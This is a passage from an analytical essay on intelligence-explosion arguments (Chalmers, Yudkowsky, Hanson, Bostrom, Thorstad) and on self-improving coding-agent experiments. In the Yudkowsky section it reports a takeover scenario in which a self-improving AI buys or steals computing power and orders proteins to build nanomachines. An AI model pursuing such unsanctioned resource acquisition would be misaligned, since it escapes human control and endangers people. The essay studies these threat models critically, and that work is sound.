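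On the other hand, the gains don't have to stay exactly proportionate for the process to reach AI++. If each gain is 98% of the one before, starting from 10%, intelligence passes the hundredfold mark after 144 generations and levels off at about 130 times its starting value. At 97%, it levels off at about 26 times. A difference of one percentage point can therefore determine whether the process reaches AI++, and nobody's intuitions about intelligence are that precise. Measurements of the returns to research are a more promising guide, though they cover only the methods and levels of ability tried so far.

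McDermott thought the argument was unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which require every increase to be at least δ. In the second case above, the system that AI₁ creates is only 5% more intelligent than AI₁, so it doesn't qualify as an AI₂ and the induction stops at the first generation.

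This reply keeps the argument valid, because McDermott's series is not a counterexample to the claim that enough steps of size δ reach AI++. But the reply does not show that real systems will take steps of that size. Chalmers accepts that one can still question the second premise, and McDermott's objection is better understood as a reason to question it.

If algorithms do reach a limit, Chalmers falls back on speed. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, which is equivalent to hundreds of people each thinking about 160 million times faster than a human. He thinks such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, even if not as far as we are beyond a mouse. It would transform the world, but Chalmers stipulates that speed alone does not count as intelligence, so he claims only that it would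 be close to AI++. Walsh doubts that speed does much for intelligence at all and, adapting a remark of Vinge's, argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This objection weakens Chalmers's argument less than it seems to, because his fast thinkers start out as geniuses or AI+ systems, which can already do research.

### The choice of scale

All of these percentages depend on how we measure intelligence. Suppose successive machines score 100, 110, 121 and 133.1, a steady gain of 10%. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the same machines score 2, 2.041, 2.083 and 2.124. The gains are now 2.07%, 2.03% and 1.99%, and they keep shrinking. A hundredfold rise on this scale, from 2 to 200, takes 4,784 generations, compared with 49 on the original scale. As Walsh notes, exponential growth on one scale is linear on its logarithm.

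This is why Chalmers restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgements. The restriction is reasonable up to a point, because changing the scale doesn't change what any machine can do. If the 49th machine can cure every disease, it can do so whatever its score. But our intuitive judgements come from comparing people with one another and with animals, so they give us little idea of what it would mean to be 10% more intelligent than the most intelligent human, let alone to make 49 such increases in a row.

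Defining δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence has a similar drawback. These definitions guarantee that enough steps will reach the multiple, which rules out one way of resisting the third premise. But they also require a measure of intelligence on which that multiple amounts to superintelligence. Chalmers accepts this requirement but does not provide such a measure.

The choice of measure can change how systems rank, as well as the distances between them. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) ranks idealised machines by the computable ordinals they know (ordinals are numbers that extend counting past the infinite). The paper assumes that a designer knows the code of the new machine and knows that the new machine's mathematical beliefs are true. Under these assumptions, the new machine is necessarily less intelligent than its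 designer, so an explosion cannot begin. The paper also describes a way to avoid this result, in which two machines design a third together and each keeps its part of the code secret from the other.

This result has little bearing on current AI systems, because the developers of a machine-learning system do not know that everything it asserts is true. But it does show that the proportionality thesis is false on some precise measures of intelligence, so anyone who defends the thesis has to say which measure they mean.

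### The argument without intelligence

Chalmers's version with the capacities G and H avoids the need for a general measure of intelligence. In its precise form, G(*x*) is the amount of some capacity that a system *x* has, such as programming ability, and G′(*x*) is the highest amount of G that *x* can give to a system it creates. Then G is self-amplifying, relative to us, if two conditions hold:

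- We can create a system with more G than we have, so that G′(us) is greater than G(us).
- Among the systems that descend from us through a series of creations with ever more G, G′ rises at least in proportion to G. If one system has 10% more G than another, it can create systems with at least 10% more G than the other can.

The explosion follows from these conditions. Let AI₀ be us, AI₁ the better system we create, and δ the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. By the second condition, the best system AI₁ can create has at least δ times as much G as the best system we can create. Our best has at least as much G as AI₁, so AI₁ can create an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and every later system, so after *n* generations G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ.

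H, the capacity we care about, need not rise in proportion to G, as long as every level of H follows from some high enough level of G. If a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G, and G rises 10% per generation, the process needs 73 generations instead of the 49 it would need if H and G rose in proportion. G also need not improve H directly. For example, better programmers may be no happier, but they may be better at creating happy systems, which makes an explosion of happiness possible if they choose to use that ability.

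These definitions make the argument easier to check, but they do not make the proportionality thesis easier to defend, because the second condition is the thesis applied to G. Calling programming ability self-amplifying therefore means claiming that the thesis holds for programming ability, and we still have to find out whether it does.

### Programming ability as a test case

Researchers have begun to build small systems in which programming ability plays the role of G. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The agent produces modified versions of its own code. The system tests each version on programming problems and keeps the successful ones as starting points for further changes. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on part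 of SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software problems.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hyperagents* that self-improvement can work for programming because both the test and the self-modification are coding tasks, so an agent that gets better at one can get better at the other. They don't expect this to hold in general. An agent that improves at writing poetry, for instance, won't necessarily improve at editing its own code.

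Even within programming, an agent's benchmark score does not always match its potential for further self-improvement. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports this finding from a related system, HGM, which therefore evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants do. In Chalmers's terms, if G is the benchmark score, a system with more G can have less capacity to produce G, which breaks the second condition. He could restrict the argument to a narrower class of agents or choose a better G, but he would need evidence that the condition holds for that choice.

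Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the dependence on coding. Their "hyperagent" combines a part that performs a task with a part that rewrites the whole program, including itself. They let hyperagents improve at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then transferred them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The transferred hyperagents were good at generating improved agents for the new task, and the rewriting part accounted for nearly all the benefit. This suggests that the ability to improve a system is at least partly separate from the ability to do any given task, and that it can carry over from one field to another. The ability to improve a system may therefore be a better candidate for G than programming ability.

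But the experiment falls far short of an intelligence explosion. The researchers froze the underlying language model, so the agents could change only the program around it. They also kept the tasks and evaluation methods fixed. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Where the argument can fail

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. A *structural* obstacle means that no interesting capacity is self-amplifying. A *correlation* obstacle means that some capacity explodes but few others increase with it. A *manifestation* obstacle, or defeater, stops systems from using capacities they have.

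One possible structural obstacle is an upper limit on intelligence not far above us. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to such a limit, and even McDermott agrees that the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation is unlikely to be the maximum possible. Bringsjord argued for a different kind of limit, claiming that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that exceeds the power of all ordinary computers, so AI can never reach AI++. Chalmers replied that AI++ doesn't need that power. If human minds are no more powerful than an ordinary computer in this sense, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class despite their enormous differences in intelligence, and nothing suggests that Einstein is near the top of it.

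The process might also fail to take off because the starting systems cannot create anything better than themselves. Walsh objects to the assumption that human intelligence is the tipping point. For the amplification premise, we assume that an AI+ already exists. If humans built it, then humans can create something more intelligent than a human. But as Walsh also points out, the AI+ may not be intelligent enough to start an explosion by creating something more intelligent than itself.

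Progress could also get stuck at a local peak, a design that every small change makes worse. Chalmers replies that designs can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are many possible paths upwards, and that a designer can also do some "hill-leaping", spotting a promising region some distance away and going straight there. Hill-leaping depends on the designer's ability to recognise a good design before building it. That ability has to improve along with everything else, so hill-leaping is one way the proportionality thesis might come true rather than independent evidence for it.

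Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. They are also the hardest to rule out by reflection, since the early generations can look much the same whether or not the gains will add up to AI++.

Correlation obstacles would limit which abilities improve in an explosion. Programming ability might rise hugely while the ability to do science, wage war or make peace improves little. Chalmers suspects that enough capacities would rise together to make the explosion interesting, but the uneven results of GPT-6 Astra are a reason for caution.

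Chalmers thinks manifestation obstacles are the most serious, and that the most likely defeaters are motivational, such as a decision not to build successors. This ranking makes sense only if the proportionality thesis is fairly secure. In 2012 he wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on that thesis and on the structure of the space of possible minds. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries in the symposium had focused on them.

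### Turing and the average human

Chalmers gives a short positive argument for the thesis. He expects a 10% increase in intelligence-related abilities to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, making the next increase well above 10%. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing with an average human. He says the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing important.

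The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes two main objections to this comparison in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, it is a single data point from the beginning of computing. Early research often brings constant or increasing returns, because nobody has yet made the easy discoveries. Sceptics can therefore accept that the proportionality thesis held in Turing's day but deny that it will hold through a long process of self-improvement. In the table above, a single observation from the first generation would fit all three columns.

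Thorstad's second objection is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they were much less capable of designing a computer. If so, this is evidence that greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater design ability. Walsh had drawn a similar distinction between being intelligent enough to do a task and being able to improve one's intelligence at it, and he considered this one of the strongest arguments against a singularity. Yampolskiy conceded that it was probably the strongest of Walsh's objections, but answered that a superintelligent system would be better than humans in every field, including AI research. That answer assumes superintelligence, which the induction is supposed to reach.

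Chalmers could avoid the confusion by making design ability his G instead of intelligence. Thorstad replies that the comparison would then fail for two reasons. It isn't clear that Turing's machines could design other machines at all, so we can't use them to show how design ability passes from creator to creation. It also isn't clear that Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's, since his achievements suggest it was far greater.

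The second objection seems decisive against the comparison as evidence. We judge Turing's design ability largely by the computer, so we cannot call the ability small and the computer large, and conclude that small differences have large effects, unless we measure the ability in some other way. The first objection is more limited. It shows that the comparison cannot establish sustained growth, but it gives no reason to think that growth will stop. Thorstad relies on a wider case to argue that it will, including evidence that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures.

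He also mentions scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction errors fall as developers add computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). He argues that, on the leading estimates, performance rises less than proportionately with these inputs. This is relevant if AI systems improve their successors mainly by making them bigger. But scaling laws describe the effect of adding resources to much the same design, while the proportionality thesis is about the effect of making the designer more intelligent. A better designer might find a method that needs fewer resources, and a scaling law for the old method would not predict how much better the new one is.

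### The superteacher

A teacher suggested to Chalmers that Good's argument might also apply to teaching. Chalmers wrote out this version, which he called an analogue or perhaps a parody. In this version, a superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion.

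Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion. People have taught others to teach for thousands of years, yet teachers have not improved by a steady proportion with each generation. Since the parody has the same form as Good's argument, that form alone does not make an intelligence explosion likely. If Good's argument is better, it must be because of some fact about AI design.

Chalmers doubts that we can teach a superteacher, since no simple extension of ordinary teacher training seems likely to produce one. He also doubts that proportionality holds for teaching. A teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who become 10% better teachers than the other's pupils. And however good teachers become, the capacity of the pupil's brain may lead to diminishing returns.

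AI design differs most clearly from teaching on this last point. A teacher has to work with whatever brain the pupil has, while an AI designer can change the architecture, the learning algorithm and the hardware. Yampolskiy lists other advantages of software, including how quickly people can copy and edit it. A new pupil has to learn everything from the beginning, but a copy of an AI system starts with everything the original learned, so each generation can build on the last.

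These differences remove a limit on teaching and make it more plausible that AI systems could keep improving for many generations. They don't show how large each improvement will be, because a designer who is free to change everything about a system may still find each useful change harder to discover than the last.

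## What is Yudkowsky's argument for a fast explosion?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks whether improvements to a mind get harder to find as the mind gets better. He treats this as a question about *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much more cognitive ability a system gains by using its ability to improve itself. The system might acquire more hardware, run faster or redesign its own algorithms. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is roughly the claim that these returns don't shrink. Chalmers supported it by comparing Turing with an average human, whereas Yudkowsky looks for evidence in the evolution of the human brain. He concludes that the returns are probably large. He thinks an AI system that began sustained self-improvement might reach superintelligence in years or months, or possibly in days or seconds.

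### The nuclear pile

In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the chain reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially.

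As Yudkowsky recounts, Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. The growth was slow because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that come out late, when the products of fission break down. The "prompt" neutrons, which atoms emit as they split, gave a *k* of only 0.9946 on their own, too low to keep the reaction going. If prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

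In both cases, doubling takes about 1,155 generations of neutrons. A generation in the real pile lasted about a tenth of a second on average, but with prompt neutrons alone it would have lasted less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on the length of each cycle as well as the gain per cycle. An AI system's cycle is short if it rewrites its own code or rents more servers, but long if it has to wait for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky notes that an investment growing by a factor of 1.001 every hour is far better than one growing a hundredfold in a year, provided the investor can keep reinvesting the gains. The hourly investment grows more than 6,300-fold in a year.

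Yudkowsky uses the uranium pile as a simple example of a process with a threshold, and doesn't argue that minds behave like uranium. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Nobody understands cognitive algorithms that well, so Yudkowsky hopes only to judge whether *k* for a self-improving AI is below 1, slightly above it or far above it.

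### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. For many problems in computer science, each equal step in performance requires several times as much computing power as the last. If *w* units of work bring a gain equal to the base-ten logarithm of *w*, a million units bring a gain of 6. Adding those 6 units to the next round of work raises the gain only to 6.0000026, and further rounds add practically nothing. In this scenario, people could build a machine as intelligent as John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve only a little more than a single copy, and human workers would be cheaper.

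In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. The world economy already works roughly like this, since people make discoveries, invest the proceeds and make more discoveries. AI systems would take over a growing share of the world's mental work, but no single system would account for more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Robin Hanson, whose 1998 model had the world economy doubling in a month to a year. Yudkowsky thinks this growth, though extremely fast by today's standards, would give people some chance to react.

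Yudkowsky defends the "intelligence explosion" scenario, in which *k* is well above 1 and the cycles are short. The first system to achieve sustained returns rewrites its software and buys or steals computing power, so it doesn't have to wait for new factories. By the time these gains run out, it is intelligent enough to predict how proteins fold. It emails designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, then uses the proteins to build molecular machines and, after that, much faster computers.

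### What hominid brains cost and how they grew

Yudkowsky's main argument is against the fizzle. If each gain in intelligence required several times as much effort as the last, evolution should have slowed down as our ancestors became more intelligent. But by his rough figures, the step from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took only 1.8 million.

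These two steps may not have increased intelligence equally, since biologists didn't choose the species names to mark equal amounts of it. Yudkowsky therefore appeals to brain size, stone tools, campfires and the shape of the throat, which affects speech. He thinks they all improved at a steady or slightly increasing rate, but calls this part of his argument hand-waving.

His argument from the brain's energy use is more careful. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation allowed it to do the same thinking with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, leaving the saved energy for something else, such as the immune system. But hominid brains grew, and ours are now about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky concedes that although this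 rules out a sharp fall in returns, it doesn't show how large the returns were.

Population genetics also limits how small the benefits of new mutations can have become. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and doing so takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 768 generations. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06% and the time about 77,000 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is longer than the time since *Homo erectus* appeared. The benefits can't have become that small, or hardly any new mutations would have spread.

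The argument is weakest where it assumes that selection pressure for intelligence stayed constant. Once hominids competed mainly by planning, talking and making tools, that pressure probably increased. Intelligence might then have risen steadily because selection grew stronger as further improvements became harder. Yudkowsky agrees that the pressure probably increased, but replies that each mutation still had to bring a noticeable advantage to spread.

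That reply is about fitness, which is not the same as cognitive ability. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a tiny cognitive improvement can greatly increase reproductive success. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, and adds that a machine working on protein folding gets no such disproportionate benefit from being slightly better. The hominid evidence therefore makes steeply diminishing returns unlikely but does not rule out milder ones. Those could be enough to prevent an explosion, since in the earlier example a one-point difference in how fast the gains shrink determined whether the process reached AI++.

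### Why self-improvement would be faster

Evolution made *Homo erectus* more intelligent than its ancestors, but *Homo erectus* couldn't use that intelligence to choose its descendants' genes. A self-improving AI system could use each improvement to look for the next.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) republished their 2008 blog posts arguing about this. Yudkowsky illustrates his argument with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at a constant speed, a graph of its position is a straight line. If its speed is always proportional to the distance it has already covered, its position grows exponentially. He calls this folding the graph in on itself. If steady pressure from evolution produced steady gains in intelligence, then a mind that applies its own intelligence to the same problem should make accelerating gains. If gains rise only with the logarithm of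 effort, as in the fizzle, folding the graph in makes little difference. The argument therefore depends heavily on the hominid evidence.

However, growth is also exponential in the combustion scenario. Constant returns, when reinvested, could produce an economy that doubles every year or a machine that doubles its intelligence every hour. To get an explosion, Yudkowsky needs increasing returns or cycles much shorter than those of the human economy. Most of his remaining claims are reasons to expect short cycles.

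### Speed, inefficiency and room above the human level

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky estimates that physics allows thought at least a million times faster than ours. A mind that fast could fit all the thinking time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing into less than 21 hours. His argument doesn't depend on a speed explosion, though, because he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips.

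A fast thinker might still have to wait for slow experiments. Yudkowsky accepts this for particle physics and astronomy, where scientists schedule every minute of accelerator or telescope time. But most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, and he infers that in most fields the limit is human thinking, not equipment. This is good evidence about researchers who think at human speed, but if they thought a million times faster, equipment would probably become the limit in most of those fields too. Yudkowsky expects a rational system to respond by investing in better equipment. He grants that building equipment takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, so this could slow an explosion as the delayed neutrons slowed Fermi's pile.

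He also thinks that human civilisation is a weaker competitor than it looks. Seven billion brains, each with about 10¹⁴ connections active about 100 times a second, perform roughly 10²⁶ operations per second. But few people are scientists, every scientist needs years of schooling, and they can share their thoughts only by speaking and writing. His example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. A team of AI systems could have copied its best player's skill to every other member. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example substantially. Even so, he suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match the human effort going into the relevant problems.

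The record of science as a whole is harder to interpret. In Yudkowsky's judgement, the number of scientists has grown enormously since 1970 while real progress has continued at about the same rate. If the cause is bureaucracy and poor communication, AI systems could avoid the problem. But if the remaining discoveries are harder, or must be made in sequence, AI systems will have the same trouble. Yudkowsky favours the institutional explanations, while admitting that the sociology of science isn't his field. Thorstad's view that good ideas get harder to find seems at least as plausible, and it would mean a lower *k*.

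Yudkowsky's case that minds can be much better than ours is stronger than his case for a fast explosion. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and we do computer science with brains that evolved largely to outwit other people. He knows of no reason why building intelligence should get sharply harder just above the human level. This supports Chalmers's view that we are not at a limit, but it has little bearing on how quickly a machine could surpass us.

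### "Bottleneck or breakthrough"

Yudkowsky therefore predicts that a self-improving system will either "bottleneck", because it can't improve itself much without outside help, or "break through" into a fast explosion. A few systems might make slow, steady progress by themselves, but he expects the range of such systems to be narrow, and any system within it to be moving towards a breakthrough.

An optimising compiler, which rewrites programs so that they run faster, is a simple example of a system that hits a bottleneck. If programmers run it on its own code, they get a faster compiler. But the faster compiler applies only the same optimisations, so running it on itself again brings no further improvement. To get past this bottleneck, a system has to make changes that help it find further improvements.

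Yudkowsky guesses that the threshold for an intelligence explosion lies well above an improved compiler but well below a machine version of von Neumann that thinks fast and runs in parallel. He thinks an explosion needs far less than Good's ultraintelligent machine, because a system could be very good at computer science and still bad at charming people. He also allows that humans may have to do most of the work of improving AI until it is about as good at computer science as they are.

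### One project or a whole economy?

Hanson also expected AI to transform the world. He counted four earlier jumps in the growth rate, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. In a post that he and Yudkowsky quote in the debate, Hanson extrapolated from these to another transition, which would take a few years at most and after which the economy would double every week to month.

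Hanson doubted that one project would leave everyone else behind. He saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10%.

Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. If a small group could become dominant by improving itself, this one was well placed to do it. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on how quickly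 a competitor's output improves its own abilities. Engelbart's software made his team somewhat more productive but didn't improve their brains.

A project's lead also depends on whether its rivals can copy what it learns. Yudkowsky compares nations with species. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had produced. Chimpanzees couldn't import hominid genes, so they fell further and further behind. He expected AI projects to resemble species, with designs too different for one to use another's improvements. But open-source chess programs had progressed quickly by sharing algorithms, which led him to take Hanson's view more seriously. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* makes the related point that rapid self-improvement alone isn't enough to put one project in control.

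So far, events have favoured Hanson on this question. The leading companies build similar kinds of models, and none is ahead on every test. Yudkowsky could respond that a lead of seven days would not matter in ordinary times but might be decisive during a fast enough explosion. That is true, but an explosion that fast would require the large returns he is trying to establish.

### Past growth rates and their causes

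Hanson relied on the *outside view*, which means forecasting from similar past cases instead of the details of the present one. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they think through this year's plans.

Yudkowsky answers with an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but the pattern shifted once the US central bank accepted higher inflation to lower unemployment, because employers and workers came to expect the inflation. A trend can be reliable for a long time and still fail when its causes change. Yudkowsky says that the human brain, one of the causes of economic growth, has hardly changed. Farming, science and computers each helped people make further discoveries, but none of them allowed people to enlarge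 their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the algorithms their brains use. AI systems could do the equivalent of all three.

This reply works best against the transitions in Hanson's series from farming onward. The two earlier transitions did involve new kinds of brain, but Yudkowsky can say that natural selection built those brains slowly and that no brain has yet redesigned itself.

In the debate, Yudkowsky accepted modest forecasts for modest changes. For example, he could believe that the economy would start doubling about every seven years if drugs raised people's IQs by five points at a time. But he objected to predicting a one-month doubling time for the next change regardless of whether it was a series of such drugs or an AI system that rewrites itself.

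Yudkowsky seems right that past growth rates are a poor guide to a world in which minds redesign themselves. Hanson himself gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that his series would not continue roughly as before. But an unreliable trend is mainly a reason for uncertainty. We need a good model of the causes to conclude that growth will be much faster than a doubling every few weeks. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had worked out his concepts for himself and hadn't shown that they could explain more familiar events. Yudkowsky admitted that his model could make only loose, qualitative predictions. Economists' models have a similar problem when applied so far from ordinary conditions. One participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about explosive growth, warns that simplifications that are harmless in normal use may not be harmless there.

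### From evolution to engineering

Yudkowsky argues that the steps in hominid evolution should be no harder for engineers than they were for natural selection, because engineers can plan ahead. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, for instance, because the intermediate forms are hard to come by, but an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and build it. He would also be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI system at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the human level, because human and chimpanzee brains share most of their structure. Anyone who could build the shared part should find the rest comparatively easy.

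The developers of today's leading systems instead trained language models on human writing, and the resulting systems could solve expert-level mathematics problems before they could reliably complete business workflows. No stage of this process corresponds to *Homo erectus*, so we can't use the time evolution needed after *Homo erectus* to estimate how hard the remaining steps are. Progress might also slow near the human level because humans wrote the examples the models learn from. Developers can get past that by training on problems whose answers a computer can check, but we can't infer from hominid evolution how far this will take them.

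Better brains may explain only part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. People also pass on knowledge through speech and writing, so discoveries accumulate over centuries among billions of people. If language was a threshold that our ancestors crossed once, AI systems can't get the same benefit by crossing it again. Yudkowsky thinks it very unlikely that all such thresholds are behind us, because humans still can't copy skills from one mind to another or edit their own source code. This is a good reason to expect further gains, but it doesn't show that they will be large. Attributing more of human success to culture also weakens his main argument, which relies on the effects of improvements in the brain.

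### Does gradual progress since 2020 count against him?

Since 2020, language models have improved through a long series of releases, with no overnight leap to superintelligence. This may not count against "bottleneck or breakthrough", because that prediction is about systems that improve themselves without outside help, and for most of this period people supplied the ideas, the data and the chips. Self-improvement experiments such as the Darwin Gödel Machine look more like bottlenecks than breakthroughs, since the coding agent improves for a while but doesn't change its underlying language model.

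Fermi's pile suggests what we might see before a breakthrough. As his team gradually withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod, the number of neutrons rose and levelled off each time, until *k* passed 1. In a pile with a steady outside source of neutrons and a *k* below 1, the level settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times what the source alone would supply:

| *k* | Level, as a multiple of the source alone |
| --- | --- |
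| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

If human researchers are the outside source and AI systems multiply their work, then progress could become ten or a hundred times faster before the AI systems could sustain it alone. We would therefore expect gradual acceleration before a breakthrough, but we would also expect it if *k* were going to stop at 0.9. Gradual acceleration does make it less likely that an obscure system will surprise everyone by starting an explosion. The strongest evidence against Yudkowsky would be a system that does nearly all of its own improvement and still makes only modest, steady progress for years, but no such system exists yet.

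Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would be mostly about algorithms has held up less well. He called it "entirely pointless" to predict AI's arrival from trends in computing power, but developers have since made large gains by training models with far more of it. He allowed that someone might set off an explosion by running a promising design on much more hardware. But if progress continues to require new chips and data centres, each cycle will have to wait for slow construction work, and growth will be slower even if *k* is well above 1.

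Yudkowsky also thought molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon after a purely cognitive solution to protein structure prediction. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of many proteins accurately, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This doesn't refute him, because AlphaFold is a specialised program and he was imagining a superintelligence that could put the predictions to use. But it is some evidence that solving a difficult cognitive problem can leave a lot of slow practical work to do.

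### Yudkowsky's position in 2025 and 2026

In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that a very fast explosion was "not necessarily a bad thing", because the outcome would depend on the system's goals. He thought it possible, though difficult, to design a system with good goals. In his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he is much more pessimistic about what developers are likely to build. The book's central claim is that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

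That claim doesn't require a fast explosion. If the book is right about what a superintelligence would do, one that took thirty years to develop could be as deadly as one that took a week. Speed matters because a slower process would give people more time to notice something was wrong and stop.

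## When does self-improvement speed up rather than slow down?

Yudkowsky used a multiplication factor *k* to describe what an explosion needs, but he had no way to measure *k*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the problem into two parts in *Superintelligence* (2014), and economists have since restated it in terms of growth rates, which can be estimated from data. Most of their estimates are close to the threshold between speeding up and slowing down.

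### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom writes the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

*Optimization power* is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one more unit. Suppose the system does its own design work, so that doubling its intelligence *I* doubles the effort. Its growth then depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

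- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, and intelligence rises by the same amount each year.
- If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the rate of change is proportional to *I*², and growth is hyperbolic.

In Bostrom's model of an explosion, recalcitrance (the difficulty of making the system more intelligent) falls. Thorstad reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures hold if human designers contribute a constant effort and the system's own effort starts out equal to theirs.

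Bostrom takes the idea of falling recalcitrance, meaning that a system becomes easier to improve, from Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposes that better chips and software double a system's capacity every 18 months, while the effort spent on improving it stays roughly constant. If the same effort keeps doubling capacity, each unit of capacity must be getting easier to add.

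Thorstad rejects both halves of this supposition. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. The effort also increased, as the research needed to keep Moore's law going grew about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom has other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, an AI system could absorb the whole Library of Congress, or a programmer could find the one missing insight. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it, and that Bostrom offers no evidence for the missing insight.

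This objection removes Bostrom's support for hyperbolic growth, but it doesn't show that progress would slow down. Progress slows only if recalcitrance rises faster than effort, so we need to know how fast each rises.

### The growth model

The standard model of research comes from the economist Charles Jones (1995). Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies a version of it to AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given stock of chips, and let *R* be research effort. Then

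growth rate of *A* is proportional to *R*^λ × *A*^(−β).

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software becomes four times as efficient, the same researchers improve it at half the previous percentage rate.

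With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. But suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

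*r* = λ/β

is above 1. This ratio is the *returns to research effort*, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research input pays for more than the next doubling.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each later doubling takes about 16% less time than the one before if β is 0.25, and about 19% more if β is 0.75. The table gives the total number of years.

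| Doublings of efficiency | β = 0.25 (*r* = 2) | β = 0.5 (*r* = 1) | β = 0.75 (*r* = 2/3) |
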